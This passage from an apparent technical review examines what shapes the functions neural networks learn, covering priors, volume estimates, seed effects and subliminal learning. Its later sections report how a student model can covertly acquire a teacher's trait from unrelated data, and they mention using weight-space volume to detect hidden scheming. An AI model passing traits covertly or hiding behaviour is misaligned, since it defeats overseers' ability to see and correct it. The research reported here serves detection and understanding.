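The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, while the trained networks had finite width. The neural tangent kernel, which also assumes infinite width, predicted training less well than the Gaussian process did, even though it includes gradient descent. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suspect that this is because the theory assumes infinitely small training steps.

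The match was much weaker when the group replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The average test error was then 13.4% for SGD but 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that appeared in both samples still accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs.

Their explanation, which they present as a heuristic, involves two regions of weight space for each function. The first contains the weights that compute the function, and its size determines the function's posterior probability. The second, the basin of attraction, contains the starting weights from which training leads to that function. If the first region is a billion times larger for one function than for another, its basin of attraction is very likely larger too, whatever the details of training. If the first regions are similar in size, those details can determine which function training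 finds. Random labels make the posterior less lopsided, so the details of training matter more. This implies that the prior is a good guide to the result of training when one candidate is vastly more probable than its rivals, but not when the candidates are close.

Training settings had smaller effects. With the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% at batch size 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered it to 2.14%. With squared error as the loss, larger batches reduced errors instead. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order, which is fair compared with the 50% error of random guessing, but more than doubling the error rate matters to anyone who uses the network.

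### From the prior to a bound on error

If training did follow the posterior, the prior would also limit how many errors a trained network makes. The link is P(S), the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, gives a bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to neural networks:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

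Here ε is the average error, on new inputs, of random networks that fit the training set. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples.

If m = 1,000, P(S) = e⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 100 and the second is ln 40,000, or 10.6. Dividing their sum by 999 gives 0.1107, so ε is at most 1 − e^(−0.1107), or about 10.5%. A random network would fit this training set only once in about 3 × 10⁴³ draws, yet the networks that fit are right on at least about 89.5% of new inputs.

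To see why, imagine a guess-and-check search that draws random weights until a network fits every training example, which takes about e¹⁰⁰ draws. A network with a true error of 20% fits 1,000 examples by luck with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰⁰, or e⁻²²³, so e¹⁰⁰ draws would almost certainly not produce such a fit. With a true error of 10%, the probability is e⁻¹⁰⁵, and a lucky fit becomes a real possibility.

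If random networks labelled inputs by coin flips, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or e⁻⁶⁹³. The bound would then be 50.6%, which guarantees no better than guessing in a task with two classes. A prior helps with a task to the extent that it makes P(S) larger than coin flips would.

The bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new inputs. It does not limit errors on inputs from a different source, and it applies to random networks that fit the data, not to networks trained with SGD.

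### When random networks provably generalize

Nobody can measure P(S) directly for a large training set. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates a lower limit on the probability that a "student" network with random weights computes the target function exactly. The paper assumes that a small "teacher" network, narrower than the student, could have produced the labels, and that each weight takes one of Q possible values, including zero.

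Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions, the teacher has 5 hidden units, and the student has 1,000, with one output and no threshold terms. Each weight has Q = 4 possible values. The student computes the teacher's function if five of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the weights leading out of the other 995 are zero. This fixes the 500 weights leading into the five copied units and the 1,000 weights leading to the output. The remaining 99,500 weights can take any value, because they feed into units whose outgoing weights are zero. A random student therefore matches the teacher with probability at least 4⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

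A theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues shows, with 95% confidence, that a random student that fits about 21,000 training examples has an error below 10%. A standard bound that counts every possible student would require about 1.4 million examples. The theorem requires fewer because a function that needs few of the weights leaves the others free to vary, so it occupies more of weight space.

Extra width in the student still carries a penalty, because each additional unit needs a parameter set to zero. The penalty grows quickly in deeper networks, where each copied unit needs a zero weight for every surplus unit in the layer below. It is much smaller if each unit has a multiplier, as with some kinds of normalization, because setting that multiplier to zero switches off the whole unit.

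Whether such a small teacher exists for real tasks is unknown. Buzaglo and colleagues use the size of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to estimate how small it would have to be. Their bound would match the 25% test error of a 50-layer residual network if a teacher with about 159,000 weights existed. They cannot check whether one exists, because standard training methods might fail to find it even if it did. They also prove a version for two-layer networks with continuous weights, which requires the training examples to lie at some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. For typical random inputs, this distance was so small that the version brought no improvement.

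### Guess-and-check against SGD

The theorem proves that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data can generalize, but it leaves open whether they do so as well as trained ones. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess-and-check on small training sets and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Pattern Search, another method that uses no gradients, did about as well. The researchers proposed that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the space. This is now known as the volume hypothesis. If it is true, SGD would need no bias toward solutions that generalize well, since most solutions would.

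Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero when the network first fits the data. The gradients are then tiny, and training practically stops.

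Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, each of which fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess-and-check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD reached 83.6% from the large starting weights and 96.3% from weights of a standard scale. The scale doesn't affect guess-and-check, because it doesn't change the labels these ReLU networks give. At the standard scale, guess-and-check made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

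They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fit the training set, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. As in the last row of the table for the two-input unit, the loss kept changing the function after the first fit. The networks had larger margins after SGD, meaning that the training images lay further from the decision boundary.

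Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but width had almost no effect on guess-and-check or on the probability that a random network fits the data. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Chiang and colleagues had compared networks with similar losses, after correcting for weight size, and found that width helps random networks too. Peleg and Hein show that a different correction reverses this result, so they rely on plain test accuracy instead.

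It is unclear how to reconcile these results with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found. One difference is that they used 10,000 training images, while the guess-and-check experiments used at most 32. Another possible difference is what counts as fitting those images. The Gaussian process had to produce outputs near −1 or +1 on them, whereas guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign. Guess-and-check therefore keeps networks that classify the training images correctly by only a small margin, and SGD moves away from these networks. However, Mingard and colleagues also found a strong, though looser, correlation with an approximate calculation that required only the right signs.

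### Measuring volumes without guessing

Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Random guesses match 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion tries, and 30 ten-class labels once in 10³⁰. To study larger training sets, researchers have borrowed methods from physics that estimate how much of weight space has a given training and test accuracy. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume its entropy.

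The Wang-Landau algorithm uses a random walk to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At each step, it changes a few weights and computes the new accuracies. It accepts the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio is above 1. It then multiplies the estimate for its current accuracies by a factor f, which makes a return to them less likely. When the walk has visited all the accuracy levels about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and repeats the process until f is almost 1.

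If one pair of accuracies has 1,000 times as many weight settings as another, an ordinary random walk would spend 1,000 times as long there. Once the estimates for the two pairs also have a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the acceptance rule cancels this difference and the walk visits both pairs equally often. The final estimates therefore give the relative volumes, even for regions far too rare for random sampling to find.

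In an early application, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used a small fully connected network that separates points on spirals. Among weights with no training errors, those in the largest volumes had very high test accuracy, which rose with the depth of the network. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a related method on four tasks. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume was generally as good as SGD's or better, which supports the volume hypothesis. The 2026 journal version reports a larger advantage in narrower networks, and in one task the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. This would fit Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD more than it helps random sampling.

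Sampling can generalize much better than training in grokking, where a network memorizes its training examples first and generalizes only much later. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, optimizers can trap a network in a solution that doesn't generalize, much as rapid cooling traps a liquid in a disordered state. The paper reports an unusually large advantage for high-volume solutions in this setting. Its simple optimizer, based on a Wang-Landau method, eliminated the delay.

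Sampled and trained networks with equal test accuracy can still differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares the two on modular arithmetic, which uses remainders after division. When both then had to memorize new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, fell to about 75%.

### Does the amount of data explain the conflict?

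Peleg and Hein used at most a few dozen training examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* proposes that this difference explains their opposite results. The researchers ran the Wang-Landau algorithm on convolutional networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images. They used two datasets with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

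To make the counting manageable, every weight was either −1 or +1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so it had 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Even with several random walks running in parallel, the longest computation took 645 hours.

With 30 MNIST images, the most common test accuracy among settings of the base network that fit the training data was 28.5%, compared with an average of 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives this gap, in percentage points, for all the networks.

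| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

With gradient descent on the whole training set at once, the gap narrowed in every row between 30 and 600 images, although for the deeper network on MNIST it widened again after 300. With SGD, the base network's gap on MNIST fell from 27.4 to 6.7 points. In three of the six cases, the gap to SGD grew between 300 and 600 images, but by at most 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

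Measuring the gap in percentage points may exaggerate the convergence, because both methods make fewer errors with more data, which leaves less room for a gap. With more data, the ratio of random sampling's error rate to gradient descent's rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, for example, the base network made 1.7 times as many errors with random sampling as with gradient descent when there were 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600.

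The proposal is plausible, and it fits the tighter correlation that Mingard and colleagues found with more data. Each volume curve also became more sharply peaked as the training set grew, so networks that fit the training data differed less in how well they generalized. But the gap never closed in these experiments, and the claim that it would close with thousands of examples relies on extrapolation and on studies that used different networks and methods. The researchers also acknowledge that networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

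The effects of width and depth on random sampling are even less settled. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* gives proofs for matrix factorization, a simplified model that represents a table of numbers as a product of other tables. Guess-and-check gets worse there as width increases, and gradient descent provably does better. Depth has the opposite effect. The experiments on standard networks show neither pattern consistently:

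| Study | Random sampling in wider networks | Random sampling in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images | about the same | worse |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 30 to 600 images | slightly better in five of six cases | mixed |
| Zhang, spirals | – | better |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, matrix factorization | worse | better |

These studies differ in their tasks, training-set sizes and types of weight, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. For now, a result about random sampling in one architecture is weak evidence about other architectures.

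### The volume around a trained network

None of these methods works for a language model, which has far too many weights and training examples. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead starts from a trained network and estimates how much of the surrounding weight space gives nearly the same behaviour. The paper measures this "local volume" using the distribution of starting weights, so the volume is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in that region.

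The method moves away from the trained weights in a random direction and finds the distance at which the outputs change by more than a set amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the region where the outputs stay within that limit. But each random direction is a mixture of all possible directions, and a few sensitive ones are enough to shorten the distance. The region may extend much further in directions that random choice almost never finds, so the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using records that the Adam optimizer keeps during training to favour directions in which the network is less sensitive.

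For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000, or about twelve zeros per weight. This is probably an underestimate, and it leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space, such as those with swapped hidden units. The figure is therefore not an estimate of P(f), and comparisons between networks are more useful than the number.

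Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison with two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume had been larger for much of training, but fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around when the loss on ordinary validation images diverged strongly from the loss on the "poison" set.

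The result fits the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't show that volume determines which solutions SGD finds. The poisoned network had to learn wrong answers on an additional set of images, which should require more precisely set weights however SGD works. The researchers think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where the loss is steepest, which distorts the distribution within each low-loss region. They find it more plausible that SGD reaches each region with probability proportional to its total volume.

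They hope local volume might eventually help detect hidden behaviour such as scheming, since a model with a concealed pattern of behaviour could occupy less volume than its visible behaviour alone would suggest. They suggest testing the volume hypothesis itself by estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour.

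## How much of the starting weights survives training

Some training recipes leave clear traces of the starting weights in the finished network, and others remove almost all of them. Das and colleagues measured this effect for the scale of the starting weights. They trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs, with starting scales between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is a common default. In the full experiment, they trained 6,250 networks, using five optimizers and five batch sizes. Their measure, initialization memory, is the spread in average test accuracy across the scales.

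With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. The gap was still about 26 points after training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, although this check used only one seed per scale.

Under the same conditions, the spread was only 4.3 points with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a strong L₂ penalty, which pulls all the weights towards zero, reduced the spread to 0.3 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a similar pull towards zero, and randomly flipped and cropped images had no measurable spread and reached 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study. The researchers tried this recipe only at the smallest and largest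 scales, so they could have missed a difference in between.

### The pace of forgetting

Das and colleagues explain why extra passes don't help by using a network with just two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by both. Let the correct product ab be 1. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. One training step therefore turns a into a − ηgb and b into b − ηga, where η is the learning rate and g depends on the current error. The imbalance D = a² − b² becomes

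D_new = D · (1 − η²g²)

The terms proportional to η cancel. With a small learning rate, η² is tiny, so D barely changes however well the network learns. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, they end near 3.02 and 0.33. If both start at 0.1, both end at 1. The two networks give the same correct answers with different weights because each has kept its initial imbalance.

Once this network fits the data exactly, g is zero and further training changes nothing. In larger networks, random differences between batches keep the gradient from vanishing, and smaller batches produce more of this noise. An L₂ penalty of strength λ shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, even when the error is zero, so D shrinks steadily. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, which breaks the cancellation and lets D change in proportion to η.

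Over K steps with batch size B, the accumulated strength of these effects is roughly

- η²K/B for batch noise
- ληK for an L₂ penalty
- ηK for Adam.

The table applies the first formula to the runs with plain SGD and no penalty, ignoring the learning rate decay used in most of them.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | η²K/B | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
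| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

Increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes multiplies η²K/B by only 17, while a tenfold increase in the learning rate multiplies it by 100. The L₂ penalty shows a similar threshold. At batch size 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a penalty with ληK = 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points, and one with ληK = 4.7 left less than 1 point. Das and colleagues use the formulas to organize their results and don't claim to have proved them for residual networks. The account is least complete for Adam, because Adam's ability to change D quickly doesn't guarantee that D shrinks.

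A large starting scale also slows SGD in these networks because they use batch normalization. This effect has little to do with the function prior. Multiplying a convolutional layer's weights by 25 leaves its normalized output almost unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Since the weights are also 25 times larger, an SGD step at the same learning rate changes them by a proportion 625 times smaller. SGD with batches of 128 took about 11 passes to fit the training images from the smallest scale and about 79 from the largest. Adam, which compensates for small gradients, took about 17 passes from the smallest scale and about 15 from the largest.

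The spread therefore probably has more to do with how far training moved the weights than with any change in the prior. In deep tanh networks without normalization, however, the scale of the starting weights does change the prior. Repeating the experiment on those networks would be useful, because a training recipe that erases the initial size of the weights might still leave a preference for complex functions.

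### Recognizing a model's seed

Averaging over seeds hides whatever remains of a single random draw. To look for such traces, *Transformers Are Born Biased* trains a small transformer on web text and compares it with its own starting network. The paper feeds both networks 10,000 random sequences and records their final hidden vectors, which training shapes less directly than the predictions. For the 50 dimensions with the highest average values in the starting network, it measures the correlation between the two networks' values across the sequences. The correlations were small and overlapped with those for a model from another seed, but they were consistently higher on average.

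A statistical test can identify the seed from this difference by pooling many dimensions. The researchers trained four models on about 10 billion tokens each, with the same text in the same order but different starting weights. The test still linked every trained model to its own starting network, with p-values below 0.003. When they paired starting networks with models from other seeds, the lowest p-value was 0.035, above their threshold of 0.01.

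The test also linked Code Llama to LLaMA-2-7B, the model it came from, after 500 billion tokens of further training. But it compared Code Llama with the finished LLaMA-2 model, so the match could come from what LLaMA-2 had learned rather than from its random starting weights.

A tiny effect can still have a tiny p-value if the sample is large. With 10,000 independent inputs, a correlation of 0.03 is about three times as large as chance typically produces, yet it accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation. The researchers compare these traces to human fingerprints. The comparison also fits because a fingerprint identifies a person without revealing how they will behave. None of these tests shows that the remaining correlation affects what a model writes.

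An untrained model's favourite token probably doesn't survive in its predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia language models start out giving all tokens similar probabilities. By about step 256 of 143,000, before they make much use of context, the models predict tokens roughly according to how common each one is in the training text.

### Subliminal learning

Shared starting weights can have a much larger effect when one network learns from another's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student model can pick up a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait.

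The simplest demonstration uses two copies of a small classifier of handwritten digits, each with three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. One copy, the teacher, is trained to classify digits, without any training on the extra outputs. The other, the student, starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 seeds. The students classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, with a range of 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing.

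In a similar experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested students whose starting weights differed from the teacher's. These students reached 9.5% accuracy, against 75.2% for students with the same starting weights as the teacher. The learning takes place in the hidden layer that the digit outputs and extra outputs share. When the researchers froze that layer and trained only the weights to the extra outputs, accuracy fell to 8.4%, the same as with no training.

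Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this works. Let Δ be the small change that one training step made to the teacher's weights, and let J list how fast the extra outputs change with each weight. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

s = ε · JᵀJΔ

where ε is a small step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

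Δ · s = ε · |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student may not move towards the teacher, but it cannot move away from it. Since Δ was a step down the gradient of the teacher's own loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

Suppose there are only two weights, with Δ = (0.2, −0.1), and one extra output that rises by 1 for each unit added to either weight. The teacher's extra output is 0.1 higher than the student's. To match it, the student raises both weights by 0.05. This moves the second weight away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between student and teacher still falls from 0.224 to 0.212.

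If the two networks start from different random weights, those weights cause most of the difference between their extra outputs. Training the student to match the teacher then moves the student in a direction that has little to do with what the teacher learned.

The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the student's gradient at each step with the gradient that would improve its digit classification. The two overlapped positively on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical directions. When they removed the overlapping part from every step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well. So a very weak alignment produced most of the effect. The small correlations found in research on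 seed fingerprints might also matter, but that research lacks a similar intervention, and nobody has shown that they do.

### Subliminal learning in language models

In experiments on language models, the teacher typically has a preference, such as for cats, and writes sequences of numbers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such sequences. The copy then named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, up from 3.1%. When the numbers came from a teacher without the preference, the rate was 2.9%.

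The shared starting weights in such experiments come from a pretrained model, so they reflect both a random draw and a great deal of training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two influences using models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They measured the share of students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows this share, followed by the median gain in probability among those students, in percentage points. "Same data" means the same order of training text for Pythia and the same body of text for OLMo.

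| What teacher and student share | Pythia, 160 million weights | OLMo, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97%, gain of 35.3 | 86%, gain of 9.6 |
| Random starting weights, different data | 47%, gain of 6.0 | 37%, gain of 2.1 |
| Same data, different starting weights | 16%, gain of 1.9 | 48%, gain of 3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, gain of 0.8 | 37%, gain of 2.5 |

Transfer was more common than chance in every row, so it does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them helped in Pythia but gave no visible advantage in OLMo. In both families, the largest drop came between sharing a whole pretrained model and sharing only its random starting weights, so most of the effect depends on how pretraining changed the weights. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, using text the students had written. With that method, even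 pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage.

Other studies have found weak transfer between different models, or none. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in a few percent of answers, while a Qwen student named it in 57% to 80%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests a skill instead of a preference. After training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, a copy of the teacher's base model improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 percentage points. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as before training.

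Even between identical models, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it weakened when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training. With one LoRA setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under matching instructions, but in 12.9% when the researchers left the instructions out. Tang and colleagues later found transfer in Pythia when training all the weights with plain SGD, so LoRA isn't essential, but the strength of the effect varies with the method.

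The theorem may also explain the digit classifier better than it explains language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to vectors that shift a model's internal signals in a fixed direction. To test this on digits, the researchers froze the classifier's weights and trained only its bias terms, which can produce such shifts. The student learned almost nothing. What is called subliminal learning may therefore have different mechanisms in the two experiments.

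### Language models trained from several seeds

Few experiments have tested whether the seed changes a language model's ordinary behaviour, because each additional seed requires another full pretraining run. The largest public set of such runs is still the 50 that van der Wal and colleagues compared, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. At each size, the runs reached similar accuracy, learned in the same stages at about the same times, and developed similar internal representations of grammar and meaning. The only two clear outliers were both at the largest size, 410 million weights, and had sudden jumps in training loss.

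Individual answers varied much more between runs. The runs' agreement score was about 0.5, which would mean that two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally common answers. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely, although van der Wal and colleagues suspect the tests are unreliable.

Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of five of these seeds at each model size. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, though every model was still getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended up about as different from each other as they had been before training.

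Models trained from different seeds agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more after training than before it. Training corrects a model less often on rare tokens, so it makes sense that chance differences last longest there.

More recent runs show a similar contrast at a larger scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds of a model with three billion weights. Their average scores on a range of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. The paper tests whether training on artificial symbol sequences beforehand improves grammar, and the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. A single run would have given a good estimate of average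 ability but could have given the wrong sign for the effect on grammar.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) also compares three seeds, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The pattern of similarities between a model's layers was nearly the same for all three. But those layers had already been trained on formal derivations, so this is weaker evidence about models that start from entirely random weights.

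In most of these comparisons, the seed also changes the order of the training text. The PolyPythias release includes models meant to differ only in their starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that those weights were the same, so they had to retrain two models for their own experiments. Any earlier study that used the released models to isolate the effect of starting weights needs checking.

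### Preferences that every seed shares

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularization during training rather than from the parameter-function map. Their results show that good training recipes erase the effect of the starting scale. However, the measure compares networks with the same architecture, so it cannot detect a preference that the architecture gives all of them. For instance, when the researchers replaced max pooling with average pooling, the nine-layer network's accuracy fell.

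The two-input unit from the first example shows how a preference can persist when initialization memory is zero. If gradient training continues indefinitely, the unit learns "x₁ or x₂" for every seed and every scale. The single training example, (1,1) mapped to 1, doesn't determine the outputs on the other three inputs, so those outputs must come from the architecture and the training method.

If the unit also has a threshold term, that term acts as a weight on a third input that is always 1, so training raises it together with the other two weights. All three eventually become positive, and the unit outputs 1 on every input. Initialization memory is again zero, but the output on (0,0) is now 1, whereas it was 0 without the threshold. Comparing seeds or scales within either architecture would not reveal this difference.

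## Which rule a network learns when several fit the data

The two-input unit's single training example fits more than one rule. Researchers have created this kind of ambiguity in larger experiments by training a network on data that two or more rules explain, then testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. These experiments are the closest laboratory counterpart to asking which goal a system will acquire. The test result alone doesn't show why the network learned one rule rather than another. The untrained network may already have favoured the rule it learned, but the training method or the data could also have made that rule easier to learn.

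### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They froze a network's weights and trained a single linear layer to identify an image's shape, colour or texture from the activations in the network's upper layers. A feature is more "decodable" the more accurately the linear layer can identify it.

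In untrained networks, colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and from a 50-layer residual network. Shape was the next most decodable feature in both designs, followed by texture. This comes close to measuring the function prior, because fitting a linear layer to a frozen random network means training only the last layer, and for very wide networks the NNGP kernel determines how well that works.

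Hermann and Lampinen then made pairs of features redundant, so that either one was enough to predict the label. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. After training on redundant colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape had become less decodable in some layers than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was more decodable. This order of colour, then shape, then texture matched the order in the untrained networks.

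The two architectures agreed, but the match rests on only two pairs of features, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. The image experiments also measured only what could be decoded, not which feature determined the network's answer when the two conflicted.

A second experiment did test which cue the networks used. The inputs were 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits contained an easy cue that a linear layer could read, and the other 16 contained a hard cue that required combining bits nonlinearly. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. To measure reliance on one cue, the researchers made the other uninformative. Even when the easy cue matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard cue, which lowered their accuracy. The easy cue was also easier to decode from the networks before training.

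Networks trained on harder features varied more from run to run. On a scale where 1 means identical internal representations, pairs of networks trained to recognize shape had an average similarity of 0.62, about the same as pairs of untrained networks. Pairs trained on texture averaged 0.41. So the random seed may matter more when the rule is hard to learn.

What a network represents most strongly can also differ from what it computes. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to report both cues, and these networks' representations were much like those of networks trained on the easy cue alone. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that the architecture, the optimizer and the training regime all affect such biases. Measuring how well a cue can be decoded from a trained network is therefore a poor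 substitute for testing the network on inputs where the cues conflict.

### Two cues in a linear unit

A small calculation shows why a match between untrained and trained preferences is hard to interpret. Suppose a linear unit with weights w₁ and w₂ receives two cues that always share the same value s in training, either +1 or −1, but the first cue is multiplied by three. The output is s(3w₁ + w₂), and training with squared error continues until the output equals s.

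Each gradient step moves w₁ three times as far as w₂, and each unit of w₁ counts three times as much in the output, so the first cue's contribution grows nine times as fast as the second's. If the weights start near zero, the trained unit gives the first cue a weight of 0.9 in the output and the second 0.1, so it follows the first cue when the two conflict.

With larger starting weights, the random seed also affects which cue the unit follows. Training changes only the combination 3w₁ + w₂, so w₁ − 3w₂ keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the trained unit follows the stronger cue in 66% of draws and the weaker cue in 34%. At a standard deviation of 0.1, it follows the stronger cue practically every time.

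Keeping only the random units that fit the training data gives exactly the same percentages, so testing finished units could never show whether the preference came from the prior or from gradient descent. Such tests can distinguish the two explanations only when hidden layers also learn.

To isolate the effect of the untrained network's preference, an experiment has to change that preference while keeping the data and training method the same. For example, it could alter the starting network so that shape is more decodable than colour. Hermann and Lampinen did not do this. The activation multiplier that made networks switch from relying on a coloured band to relying on a handwritten digit comes closer, but it stays in place during training, so it changes the training process as well as the initial preference.

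### Simple cues and the order of learning

Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks can rely entirely on the simplest cue, even when a more complex one predicts better, as Paren (2026) recounts in *Sometimes less is more*. Combining several networks did little to reduce this reliance. In 2021, Scimeca and colleagues attributed the preference for simple cues to the larger volume of weight space that simple solutions fill. This explanation works only where training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.

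Another explanation is that networks learn simple cues first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, edited photographs so that the range of values at each pixel matched that of another class, while the objects remained recognizable. Image classifiers tended to put the edited photographs in the other class between about steps 16 and 4,096 of training, most often around step 512. Later they used more complex patterns and lost this tendency.

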